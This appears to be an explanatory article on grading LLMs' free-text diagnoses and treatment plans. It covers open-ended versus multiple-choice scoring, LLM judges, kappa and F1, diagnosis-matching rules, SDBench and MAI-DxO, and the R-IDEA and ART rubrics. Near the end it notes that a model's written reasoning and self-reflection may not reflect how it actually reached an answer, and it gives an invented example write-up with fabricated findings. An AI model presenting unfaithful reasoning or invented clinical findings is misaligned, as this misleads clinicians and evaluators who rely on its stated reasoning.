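# How open-ended diagnosis and treatment planning by large language models is graded

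## Why does multiple-choice accuracy say so little about clinical reasoning?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to write text from very large amounts of existing text. For years researchers have measured what these models know about medicine with exam questions that briefly describe a patient and offer a handful of possible answers, one of them correct. A computer can mark each answer by comparing a letter with a key. The best models now get nearly every question on some licensing exams right, and researchers increasingly set open-ended tasks instead. The model reads a patient case and, with no options to choose from, writes a diagnosis or treatment plan in free text. A grader then judges the text, usually by comparing it with a reference answer, which is the diagnosis, plan or reasoning that physicians wrote for the purpose or took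 from a published case.

A multiple-choice question tests only a small part of what a doctor does between first hearing a patient's complaint and prescribing treatment. Researchers therefore grade free-text answers, even though this takes far more work than checking letters against an answer key and graders disagree about the results.

### One patient, from complaint to treatment

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman tells her doctor that she has been out of breath on the stairs for two days. She has slept badly and wonders whether her new cat is the cause. The doctor asks about chest pain, fever, travel and operations, and learns that a surgeon replaced her right knee three weeks ago. Her right calf is sore, which she blames on the surgery. Her pulse is 112 beats a minute and her blood oxygen saturation is 91%, where 95% or more is normal. Her lungs sound clear, and her right calf is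 visibly thicker than her left.

The doctor summarizes this in one sentence: a 61-year-old woman, three weeks after knee surgery, with sudden breathlessness, a fast pulse, low oxygen, clear lungs and one swollen leg. Medical teachers call such a summary the problem representation. To write it, the doctor has to decide which details matter, such as the operation, and which probably don't, such as the cat.

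The next step is the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the arteries of the lung, ranks first because it fits the findings and can kill quickly. Pneumonia, heart failure, a heart attack and anaemia from blood loss during the operation rank lower.

The work-up is the set of tests and examinations the doctor orders to tell these possibilities apart. A heart tracing, a chest X-ray and a blood count help check for causes other than a clot. The D-dimer blood test, which detects fragments of dissolving clot, is a poor choice here because recent surgery raises the result even without a clot, and a normal result would not rule out a clot in a patient this likely to have one. So the doctor orders a CT scan of the lung arteries and checks her kidneys, which have to clear the contrast dye. The scan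 shows clots in the right lung.

Management covers every decision about what to do for the patient, including tests, treatment, monitoring and referral. She needs an anticoagulant, a drug that stops the clot from growing, and the doctor might well have started it before the scan if the scan had been hours away. But she has a three-week-old wound that could bleed, so the doctor calls the surgeon. Her kidney function affects the choice of drug and the dose. Her oxygen is low, so she needs to be admitted to hospital. Someone also has to decide how long she takes the drug, when she comes back, and which symptoms mean she should come back sooner.

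Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe the same process in terms from logic. In abduction, the doctor uses the first findings to list plausible diagnoses. In deduction, the doctor works out what each diagnosis would predict and picks tests that discriminate between them. In induction, the doctor weighs the evidence and settles on the most probable diagnosis. The process runs in cycles, so if the scan had been clean, the doctor would have gone back to the list.

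### What the exam version leaves out

An exam question about this patient might read: "A 61-year-old woman has been short of breath for two days. She had a knee replacement three weeks ago. Her pulse is 112, her oxygen saturation is 91%, her lungs are clear and her right calf is swollen. What is the most likely diagnosis: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart failure or a panic attack?"

The exam writer has already done much of the doctor's work. The writer has removed the irrelevant cat and included the operation without anyone having to ask about it, so the candidate doesn't have to form the problem representation. The four options amount to a differential diagnosis. A candidate who would never have thought of embolism can still recognise it in the list, an effect that testing researchers call cueing. The candidate can also eliminate options, since clear lungs count against pneumonia and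 heart failure, and low oxygen counts against panic. The candidate doesn't have to plan the work-up or the management. A blind guess is right one time in four, and a correct guess earns the same mark as a careful argument.

Adding options makes guessing harder, but the question can still supply findings that a clinician would have to gather. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ten-option question about a 47-year-old man with sudden severe chest pain. The answer is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A guesser has only a one in ten chance of choosing it, but the text mentions a heart murmur and weak pulses in both groins. Someone has therefore already recognized the need to listen to the heart and feel for the pulses, and has done both.

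Exams include questions about the next test or the next drug, but a score usually counts each one separately. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* objects to this, arguing that a clinical encounter is a connected sequence from symptoms through tests to treatment and follow-up. If a model gets each of four linked decisions right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right in only about 66% of cases.

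### The same questions with and without options

The cleanest way to measure how much the options help is to give a model the same questions with and without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this in *From Small to Large* (September 2026), using twelve models and 2,576 questions. Of these, 1,273 came from MedQA, a widely used set of US licensing exam questions, 1,000 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and 303 from MedBullets, a bank of practice cases for the US exams. When the options were missing, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer meant the same thing as the correct option.

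Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every one of the twelve models lost ground, by between 24 and 40 percentage points. Results for seven of them show the spread:

| Model (September 2026) | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% |
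| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% |

Removing the answer options also changes how the models rank. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted for medicine, scores almost nine points higher than the general-purpose GPT-OSS 20B with the options and slightly lower without them. A hospital choosing between the two on multiple-choice scores would therefore pick the model that does slightly worse when no options are given.

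Nananukul and Kejriwal also ran the experiment in reverse, showing each model only the options and having it reconstruct the missing question. The two best models succeeded for about a quarter of the questions. A further model inspected 120 of the successful reconstructions. It rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the exams. Four options can contain enough information to reveal what the question is about.

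The 31-point drop nonetheless overstates the gaps in the models' knowledge, because the researchers kept every question, including those that make no sense without their options. One begins "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which many different statements could correctly complete. By contrast, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) includes in its open-ended version only the questions that a reader can answer from their text alone.

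*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because all 1,035 of its cases ask for a diagnosis. Seven models, mostly small and none of them leading at the time, averaged 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without. On the 174 diagnostic questions from MedMCQA, removing the options lowered accuracy by 14 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal, who used MedMCQA questions of every sort, found a drop of nearly 36 points. The two teams tested different models, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is the pattern we would expect if badly posed questions account for a good part of the larger drop.

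Fang and colleagues also marked answers differently. Their judge was given the original options, but not the key, and picked whichever one the free-text answer described. This is more forgiving, since a vague answer can be matched to the right option just because no other option fits better. Two physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the judge had accepted, so the true open-ended accuracy may be lower than 57%. The matching method can itself cause a drop in accuracy. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of how multiple-choice scores depend on format, hiding the options reduced accuracy only slightly when an LLM matched answers to options afterwards, but greatly when a measure of textual similarity was used instead.

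Bajwa and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They used 162 vignettes from MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark whose questions have up to ten options, and had physicians rather than a model grade the free-text answers. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.9% for DeepSeek R1, tested in March 2025, and from 90.7% to 88.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, tested in early 2026. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few vignettes the study could easily have missed a real loss of several points. The physicians judged 17 of Gemini 3 Pro's 18 open-ended answers that did not match the key to be clinically reasonable. Counting those as correct would raise its score to 161 out of 162. The way a grader treats reasonable answers that differ from the key can therefore affect the score more than removing the options does.

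Options can also mislead a model. Gemini 3 Pro answered eight of the vignettes wrongly with the options in view and correctly without them. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, saw something similar in a set of difficult real cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images. Seven AI systems answered the six cases that exist in both formats, giving 42 pairs of answers. The verdict changed with the format in 16 pairs. In ten of these the system passed only in free text, and in six it passed only with options. The researchers had based some of the wrong options on mistakes the systems made in free text, so those options were likely to mislead them. They also failed any system that picked the right option after misreading the image, which makes their multiple-choice marking unusually strict. Six cases is a very small sample, and one case, about the neck, accounted for six of the ten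 pairs in which the system passed only in free text.

Giving a model answer options raises its score by almost nothing to more than 30 points, depending on the model, the question and the marking. Researchers have to measure open-ended performance directly, because no standard correction can estimate it from an exam score.

### Where the exams stand in 2026

Licensing exams largely no longer distinguish good models from better ones. In *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026) worked with the institute that sets the German exams to test models on 7,485 official questions from 2019 to 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.31% correctly on the exam students take after their second year and 98.37% on the one after their fifth. GPT-5.4 scored 98.48% and 97.30%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.93% and 97.30%. On the questions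 without images, students averaged 71% and 75%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than it did overall.

These results matter more than another high score on MedQA would, because the institute restricts access to its questions. MedQA is public, and an earlier study that Cirkel and colleagues cite found that 99% of its test questions overlap detectably with Dolma, an open collection of text for training models. Memorised questions could therefore explain part of a high MedQA score, but they are much less likely to explain the German score.

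Scores on other exams are similar. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on the Japanese national exam. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to show progress. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) page still lists the final standings from April, when OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, remained first at 96.52% after more than a year of newer releases.

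Harder exams still leave models room to improve. *Performance of large language models* tested models on the British specialist exam in urology. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the indicative threshold of 74%, while Grok 4.1 failed in every run. Nananukul and Kejriwal call only MedQA, the licensing exam, saturated. Their best score on it was 94.7%, against 87% for human experts, but their best on MedMCQA was 83.8%, against 90%. Flaws in the answer keys probably explain some of the remaining gap. With a fourth set of questions included, all twelve of their models missed the same 107 questions out of 3,076. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys, it judged 65 of those 107 answers to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option.

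### What a grader can judge in free text

Suppose a model receives the breathless woman's case without answer options and writes a page about it. A grader can judge the final answer, here "pulmonary embolism", and the plan, including the scan, drug, dose and hospital admission. A grader can also judge the expressed reasoning, which is what the model writes down and may differ from whatever produced the answer. One response can do well on one of these and badly on another. A model might correctly name embolism, justify it with a fever the patient never had, and send her home on a drug her kidneys cannot clear.

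Grading methods differ in what they assess. Some check only the diagnosis. MedR-Bench, a benchmark built from published case reports, scores the written reasoning step by step. In ClinEdge, Sharma and colleagues give each free-text response a pass only if acting on it would be acceptable care for that patient, and separately score its accuracy, reasoning, thoroughness and clinical relevance from 1 to 5.

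Researchers usually give graders a rubric, a written guide to what earns or loses points, to keep their scoring consistent. A rubric can consist of many criteria, each judged separately and with its own point value, as in OpenAI's HealthBench. For the woman with the clot, an answer might earn three points under one criterion for checking kidney function before choosing the anticoagulant, and lose five under another for discharging her with an oxygen saturation of 91%.

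The grader is either a physician or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's response. Physicians bring clinical experience, but their time is expensive and a benchmark can need tens of thousands of verdicts. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $105 for an LLM judge's verdicts on more than 60,000 outputs, far too little to hire physicians for the same work. To check the quality of a judge's verdicts, researchers mostly measure how often it agrees with physicians and how often physicians agree with each other.

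### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of responses to which two graders give the same verdict. Imagine two graders who each read the same 100 responses and each pass 80 of them. They agree on 70 passes and 10 fails:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

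The graders agree on 80% of responses, but two graders who each passed 80% of responses at random would agree on 68% by chance alone. Both would pass a response with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, and both would fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the graders' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the observed agreement is 0.80 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance.

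The same percentage agreement can correspond to a very different kappa. In Fang and colleagues' check, physicians agreed with the LLM judge on 80.7% of ratings, almost the figure in the example, yet kappa was 0.72. The physicians were choosing among several possible diagnoses instead of between pass and fail, so they were far less likely to agree by chance. The two published figures imply chance agreement of only about 31%. The physicians agreed with each other on 84.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.75, so the judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

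Researchers often use macro-F1 when an LLM judge marks each rubric criterion as "met" or "not met" and a physician's labels serve as the reference. For each label, precision is the fraction of the judge's uses that match the physician's, and recall is the fraction of the physician's uses that the judge reproduces. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two labels' F1 scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one.

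If Grader A in the table above is the physician, Grader B is the judge, and "pass" means "met", then precision and recall for "met" are both 70/80, which gives an F1 of 0.875. For "not met" both are 10/20, which gives an F1 of 0.50, so macro-F1 is about 0.69. A judge that marked everything as "met" would still agree with the physician 80% of the time, but its F1 for "not met" would be 0, its macro-F1 would fall to 0.44, and its kappa would be 0.

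## How is a free-text diagnosis marked right or wrong?

The diagnosis is usually the easiest part of a free-text answer to grade, because the grader only has to compare a few words with a reference. But the reference has to be correct, and someone has to decide how closely the model's diagnosis must match it.

### Where reference diagnoses come from

Many studies take their cases from the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes. At each conference, a physician reasons through a patient's history without knowing the outcome. A pathologist or another specialist then reveals the diagnosis and the biopsy or test that settled it, so these reference diagnoses are among the best supported by evidence.

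The final diagnoses in NEJM cases can still be awkward to grade against. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, collected 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025. One final diagnosis is "Covid-19 pneumonia", but another is "Neonatal hypoglycaemia due to a biologically active teratoma" (low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a tumour). A model that answers only "teratoma" or only "neonatal hypoglycaemia" has named the cause or the effect but not both. The journal also chooses cases for their difficulty and teaching value. As Nori and colleagues point out, none of these patients turns out to be healthy or to have something harmless, so the cases can't be used to measure how often a model diagnoses a disease that isn't there.

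Case reports from other journals are far more numerous, but the evidence for the diagnosis varies more. One report may rest on a biopsy and another on the patient getting better after treatment. The people who write case reports also already know the diagnosis, and they tend to leave out false leads and keep the details that turned out to matter. This can make the diagnosis easier to reach from the report than it was from seeing the patient.

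Hospital records cover more ordinary patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study that used emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three points, from triage (the first quick assessment on arrival) to admission. But the reference diagnosis in such cases is often only what the treating doctors concluded. If a patient recovers on antibiotics, "pneumonia" may stay in the record even if it was wrong, and a model that correctly disagrees is marked wrong. A record can also list only "chest pain", so a grader can't use it to check a more specific answer.

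### One list under several rules

In another invented case, a 74-year-old woman has had a headache for three weeks. Her jaw hurts when she chews, and a blood test shows marked inflammation. A biopsy of the artery at her temple reveals giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can blind a patient unless doctors treat it quickly with steroids. The reference diagnosis is "giant cell arteritis". A model that has not seen the biopsy offers this differential:

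1. Temporomandibular joint disorder
2. Trigeminal neuralgia
3. Temporal arteritis
4. Migraine
5. Sinusitis

"Temporal arteritis" is an older name for giant cell arteritis, so the model listed the right disease third. Whether it earns any credit depends on the grading rule.

Under an exact-match rule, a diagnosis is correct only if it has the same wording as the reference. An equivalent-match rule also accepts synonyms. Researchers usually combine equivalent matching with top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the model's list. If the correct diagnosis is second or third on the list, the model fails at top-1 but passes at top-3.

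The Bond scale gives partial credit. Bond and colleagues published it in 2012 in an evaluation of differential diagnosis generators, older computer programs that turned a patient's findings into a list of possible diseases. A list gets 5 points if it contains the correct diagnosis and 4 if it contains something very close. It gets 3 if the nearest entry is closely related and might have helped the doctor, and 2 if the nearest entry is related but unlikely to help. There is no score of 1, and a list gets 0 if nothing on it comes close.

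The table also shows how the list would be scored if its third entry were "large-vessel vasculitis", the small family of diseases that includes giant cell arteritis.

| Rule | "Temporal arteritis" in third place | "Large-vessel vasculitis" in third place |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, anywhere on the list | Wrong | Wrong |
| Top-1, synonyms accepted | Wrong | Wrong |
| Top-3, synonyms accepted | Right | Probably wrong |
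| Bond scale | 5 | Probably 4 |

The original list gets full marks at top-3 and on the Bond scale, even though a doctor who acted only on its first entry would treat this woman's jaw joint while her sight was at risk. Both measures ignore the order of the entries they cover. Ignoring order is defensible if a physician will read the list, because the third entry may be enough to prompt a biopsy, but it is much harder to defend for a system that will act on its own answer.

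Longer lists also give a model more chances to be right. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) asked for ten diagnoses per case. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of recent NEJM cases. GPT-5 solved 42% of them when the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in its top ten, 14% when it had to be in the top three, and 12% when it had to be first. The top-ten score is more than three times the top-one score, so a figure for "diagnostic accuracy" means little without the number of diagnoses counted.

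### Deciding whether two names mean the same disease

Under every rule except exact match, someone or something must decide whether two phrases describe the same disease. For a long time, computers made this comparison by counting shared words, which takes little computation and gives the same result every time. ROUGE-1, a common measure of this type, is an F1 score computed on the words shared by the answer and the reference.

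"Temporal arteritis" is another name for "giant cell arteritis", but the two terms share only one word. When "giant cell arteritis" is the reference, that word is one of the answer's two (precision 1/2) and one of the reference's three (recall 1/3), so F1 is 0.40. "Giant cell tumour", usually a growth in bone, shares two words out of three and scores 0.67, and "not giant cell arteritis" scores 0.86. The correct answer scores lowest because F1 counts shared words without accounting for their meaning. Measures based on longer runs of words have the same problem and would give "temporal arteritis" a score of 0.

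Researchers therefore increasingly use an LLM to judge whether the model's answer means the same as the reference. The judge receives both, usually with written instructions. This works well for plain synonyms, such as "temporal arteritis" for giant cell arteritis. Partly right answers are harder to grade, and their marks depend heavily on the instructions.

In 2025, Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the judge and had physicians write a five-point scale for it. The scale covers the core disease, its cause, its site in the body, and how specific and complete the diagnosis is. The judge could also read the full case. The last column of the table gives invented examples for a patient whose reference diagnosis is "infective endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus*", an infection of a heart valve.

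| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the reference, or correctly more specific | *Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis |
| 4 | Right disease, with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | Right general category, but a major error, or an unrelated diagnosis added | Fungal endocarditis |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common | Heart failure from a leaking valve |
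| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Kidney stones |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's management would stay largely the same. This cutoff is sensible, but it makes the grade depend on a judgment about treatment, on which doctors can differ. Nori and colleagues say, for example, that "bacterial endocarditis" leads to the same treatment decisions whether or not the diagnosis names *Staphylococcus*. That may be true at the start of treatment, but the later choice of antibiotic depends on the organism, so a strict grader could reasonably want it named.

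The scale also penalises hedging, unlike top-10 accuracy or the Bond scale. A model that answers "endocarditis and lupus" when the patient has only endocarditis gets a 3 and fails.

To check the judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses, half from the company's most accurate system and half from human doctors. When the scores were converted to right or wrong, the physicians disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought the judge was too strict. Kappa was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Most of the system's diagnoses were correct, which raises the agreement expected by chance, so a few disagreements reduce kappa sharply. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge graded the system less fairly.

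Other judges do less well with less guidance. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models grade a set of answers to NEJM cases with only the published Bond scale as guidance. The models' average scores ranged from 71% of the maximum (Claude Opus 4.6) to 80% (GPT-5), while physicians gave 88%. It is therefore risky to compare two published accuracy figures unless the same judge produced both.

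### When the model has to ask for the findings

In the evaluations described so far, the model reads a complete case before answering. Some benchmarks require it to request information first. One MedR-Bench task works this way, as does all of Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which uses the 304 NEJM cases.

A case in SDBench opens with two or three sentences about the patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman who came to hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. The system being evaluated can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. Its test orders must be specific, so it can order a "CBC" (complete blood count) but not "blood work".

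A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and answers the requests. It gives a finding only in reply to a question or order that would have produced it in a clinic, and it does not interpret results or offer hints. In early trials, the systems and physicians often requested tests missing from the published case. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", which hinted that the request led away from the answer. Nori and colleagues therefore had it make up a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case.

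Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussion, they decided that none gave the diagnosis away. Such a review would not detect the bias that arises because the gatekeeper is given the published diagnosis and invents results consistent with it. If that diagnosis is wrong or incomplete, the invented results will support the error.

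SDBench also estimates the cost of each work-up, because a system could otherwise raise its accuracy by ordering every available test. Each run of questions counts as one physician visit and costs $300. A language model converts each test order into the billing codes American hospitals use and looks up the price in one large health system's 2023 list. In the 2025 results, o3 working alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and spent $7,850 per case, while the physicians spent $2,963. The prices are rough and leave out pain, risk and waiting time, but they apply equally to everyone tested.

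### MAI-DxO and the doctors

Microsoft built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) for this kind of task. It is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model play a panel of five doctors, who debate before each step. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth suggests cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

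In one case from 2025, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

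凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the peer-reviewed study, describes a newer example. The patient had months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on the nerves and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy. Scoring a single final diagnosis shows the difference between these two answers, which a list of ten vague possibilities might have hidden by including scurvy near the bottom.

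*Science* published the peer-reviewed study on October 22, 2026. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 NEJM cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A version tuned to save money reached 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the underlying models.

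The benchmark now has a second set of cases, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe on its website, *SDBench*, as drawn from anonymised hospital records. These are more typical emergency patients, and MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of them correctly, against 47% for physicians. The new cases partly address the complaint that NEJM cases are too exotic, but their reference diagnoses have the weaknesses of hospital records.

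It is unclear how much of this is due to the panel. Сизов notes that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French report, adds that the panel's gains are limited in emergency cases. The 2025 results had already suggested limits to the panel's effect. It raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average across many models. For o3, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the clearer gain was in cost.

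The comparison with doctors drew the most criticism. In 2025 Microsoft reported 85.5% accuracy for the best version of MAI-DxO and 19.9% for 21 American and British physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objected that the physicians were all generalists and worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI. No doctor would work like that with such a patient. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the NEJM cases are online, and a physician could have found the answer by typing in the symptoms. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have turned the comparison into one between two AI systems.

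That explains the ban but doesn't make the comparison fair. The 2026 study went further by reporting physicians' results both with and without textbooks and online references. Physicians diagnosed 36% of the NEJM cases correctly with these resources and 22% without them, so the critics were right that the resources matter. But 36% is still 47 points below MAI-DxO's accuracy, and any doctor who came across the original article would only have narrowed the gap.

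The other part of the objection still holds, because Microsoft did not test specialists or teams, whereas a family doctor who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could master the full range of NEJM cases, and ask whether the proper comparison is with one physician or a whole hospital team. Effort may also matter, since the physicians in the 2025 study had no time limit but spent an average of just under 12 minutes on cases that experts discuss at length in a journal. The 83% and 36% figures therefore compare MAI-DxO with generalists who could look things up but could not refer the patient, which is a narrower comparison than one between AI and doctors in general.

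Microsoft plans to test the system next on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, where it will help with triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments, because newly arrived patients have no published diagnosis to check against.

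## How do physicians score the reasoning itself?

Graders have to assess the argument for a diagnosis to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. A reference answer helps less with this, because two good doctors can reach the same diagnosis through different reasoning. Medical teachers have the same difficulty with students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Thammasitboon, Rencic and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART)* that expert diagnosticians often rely on experience and may not know how they reached a conclusion. Teachers have therefore built assessment tools that list what a well-reasoned note or presentation should contain, and researchers now apply some of them to language models.

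### IDEA and R-IDEA

A hospital doctor who admits a patient writes a note that ends with an assessment of what is probably wrong and why. In 2015 Baker and colleagues published IDEA, a form for scoring medical students' admission notes. The letters stand for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives. Graders rated each part on a three-point scale, but the form didn't describe what a note needed to earn each score.

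*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA. To develop it, four physicians scored 90 admission notes from a New York hospital over three rounds, discussed the scores on which they differed, and wrote down what each point required. R-IDEA replaces much of the grader's impression with counting, and physicians using it agreed more closely than they had with the old form.

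Suppose a model writes this about the breathless woman with the new knee:

> A 61-year-old woman who had a knee replacement three weeks ago has had acute breathlessness for two days. The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, because her right calf is swollen and her oxygen saturation is 91%. Pneumonia is less likely because her lungs are clear. A heart attack is also possible.

R-IDEA scores it out of 10:

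| Part | What earns points | In this write-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and a medical term that frames the problem | Knee replacement, breathlessness, two days, "acute" | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | 1 for a list or ranking that is only implied, or for a mere category such as "cardiac"; 2 for specific diagnoses in an explicit order | Embolism first, pneumonia "less likely" | 2 |
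| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | 1 for one objective finding; 2 for two or more | Swollen calf, low oxygen | 2 |
| Alternatives explained (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | Clear lungs, against pneumonia | 1 |
| Total | | | 9 |

A score of 6 or more counts as high quality. The four physicians chose that threshold partly by deciding what share of notes they would be willing to fail, so it is not a purely clinical standard. Of 252 real notes by 30 residents and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty), 53% reached it, and the average score was 5.75. The trainees scored 3.37 out of 4 on the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 on the alternatives. Schaye and colleagues think the trainees scored low on alternatives because they spent less time explaining them, rather than because they lacked a separate skill. This matters for any comparison with a language model, which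 can write out the evidence against five alternatives in seconds.

Now suppose a second model writes this about the same woman:

> A 61-year-old woman, three weeks after a knee replacement, has had acute breathlessness for two days. Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis because she has a fever of 39 °C and crackles at the base of the right lung. Pulmonary embolism is less likely because her calves are the same size and her oxygen saturation is normal. She can go home with antibiotics.

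This write-up gets 10 on the scoring sheet alone. It gives two findings for the leading diagnosis and two against an alternative, one more than the first write-up gave. But all four findings are false, and the plan could kill the patient. The physicians who developed R-IDEA could not have caught these errors, because they saw only part of each patient's record. They scored whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate, although Schaye and colleagues expect a supervising doctor to judge both. A grader who has the full case can refuse credit for an invented fever, but R-IDEA has no way to subtract points for it. It also has no part that covers tests or treatment.

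### The Assessment of Reasoning Tool

Some of what R-IDEA leaves out is in the Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART), which a committee of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine developed for teachers listening to a trainee present a patient aloud. It has five domains:

- gathering information to test particular hypotheses
- stating the problem representation
- ranking the differential diagnosis, including any dangerous condition that a doctor must not miss
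- choosing tests that are worth doing, given how likely each condition is
- metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking

The teacher rates each of the first four as minimal, partial or complete, rates metacognition on two levels, and adds an overall judgment. In the case of the breathless woman, a trainee would get credit for asking about recent operations, because they affect the chance of a clot, and for ordering the CT scan instead of the D-dimer test. R-IDEA gives no points for either. But ART, like R-IDEA, records whether a behaviour is present, not how well the trainee carries it out.

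Thammasitboon and colleagues had to leave out parts of reasoning that a listener cannot observe. They dropped a domain on illness scripts, the mental pictures of typical diseases that doctors compare with a patient. They also decided against having teachers identify a trainee's biases, and had them assess metacognition, the trainee's reflection on their own thinking, instead. Even hypothesis-directed questioning is partly subconscious, so the teacher has to infer it. *Teaching Diagnostic Reasoning to Faculty Using an Assessment for Learning Tool* (Cohen, Sur and colleagues, 2020) describes two workshops that taught the instrument to 34 participants. Some participants doubted that what trainees say when prompted to reflect matches what they do.

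Those doubts are stronger for a language model, which can write "I may be settling on embolism too early" whether or not anything of the kind happened while it produced the answer. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an October review by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), makes the similar point that the metacognition ratings work only if the speaker is sincere. ART's domain on gathering information has little to measure when the model receives a finished case. ART was also meant for feedback, not examinations, and its main use with models so far is as a source of ideas for new rubrics.

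### The script concordance test

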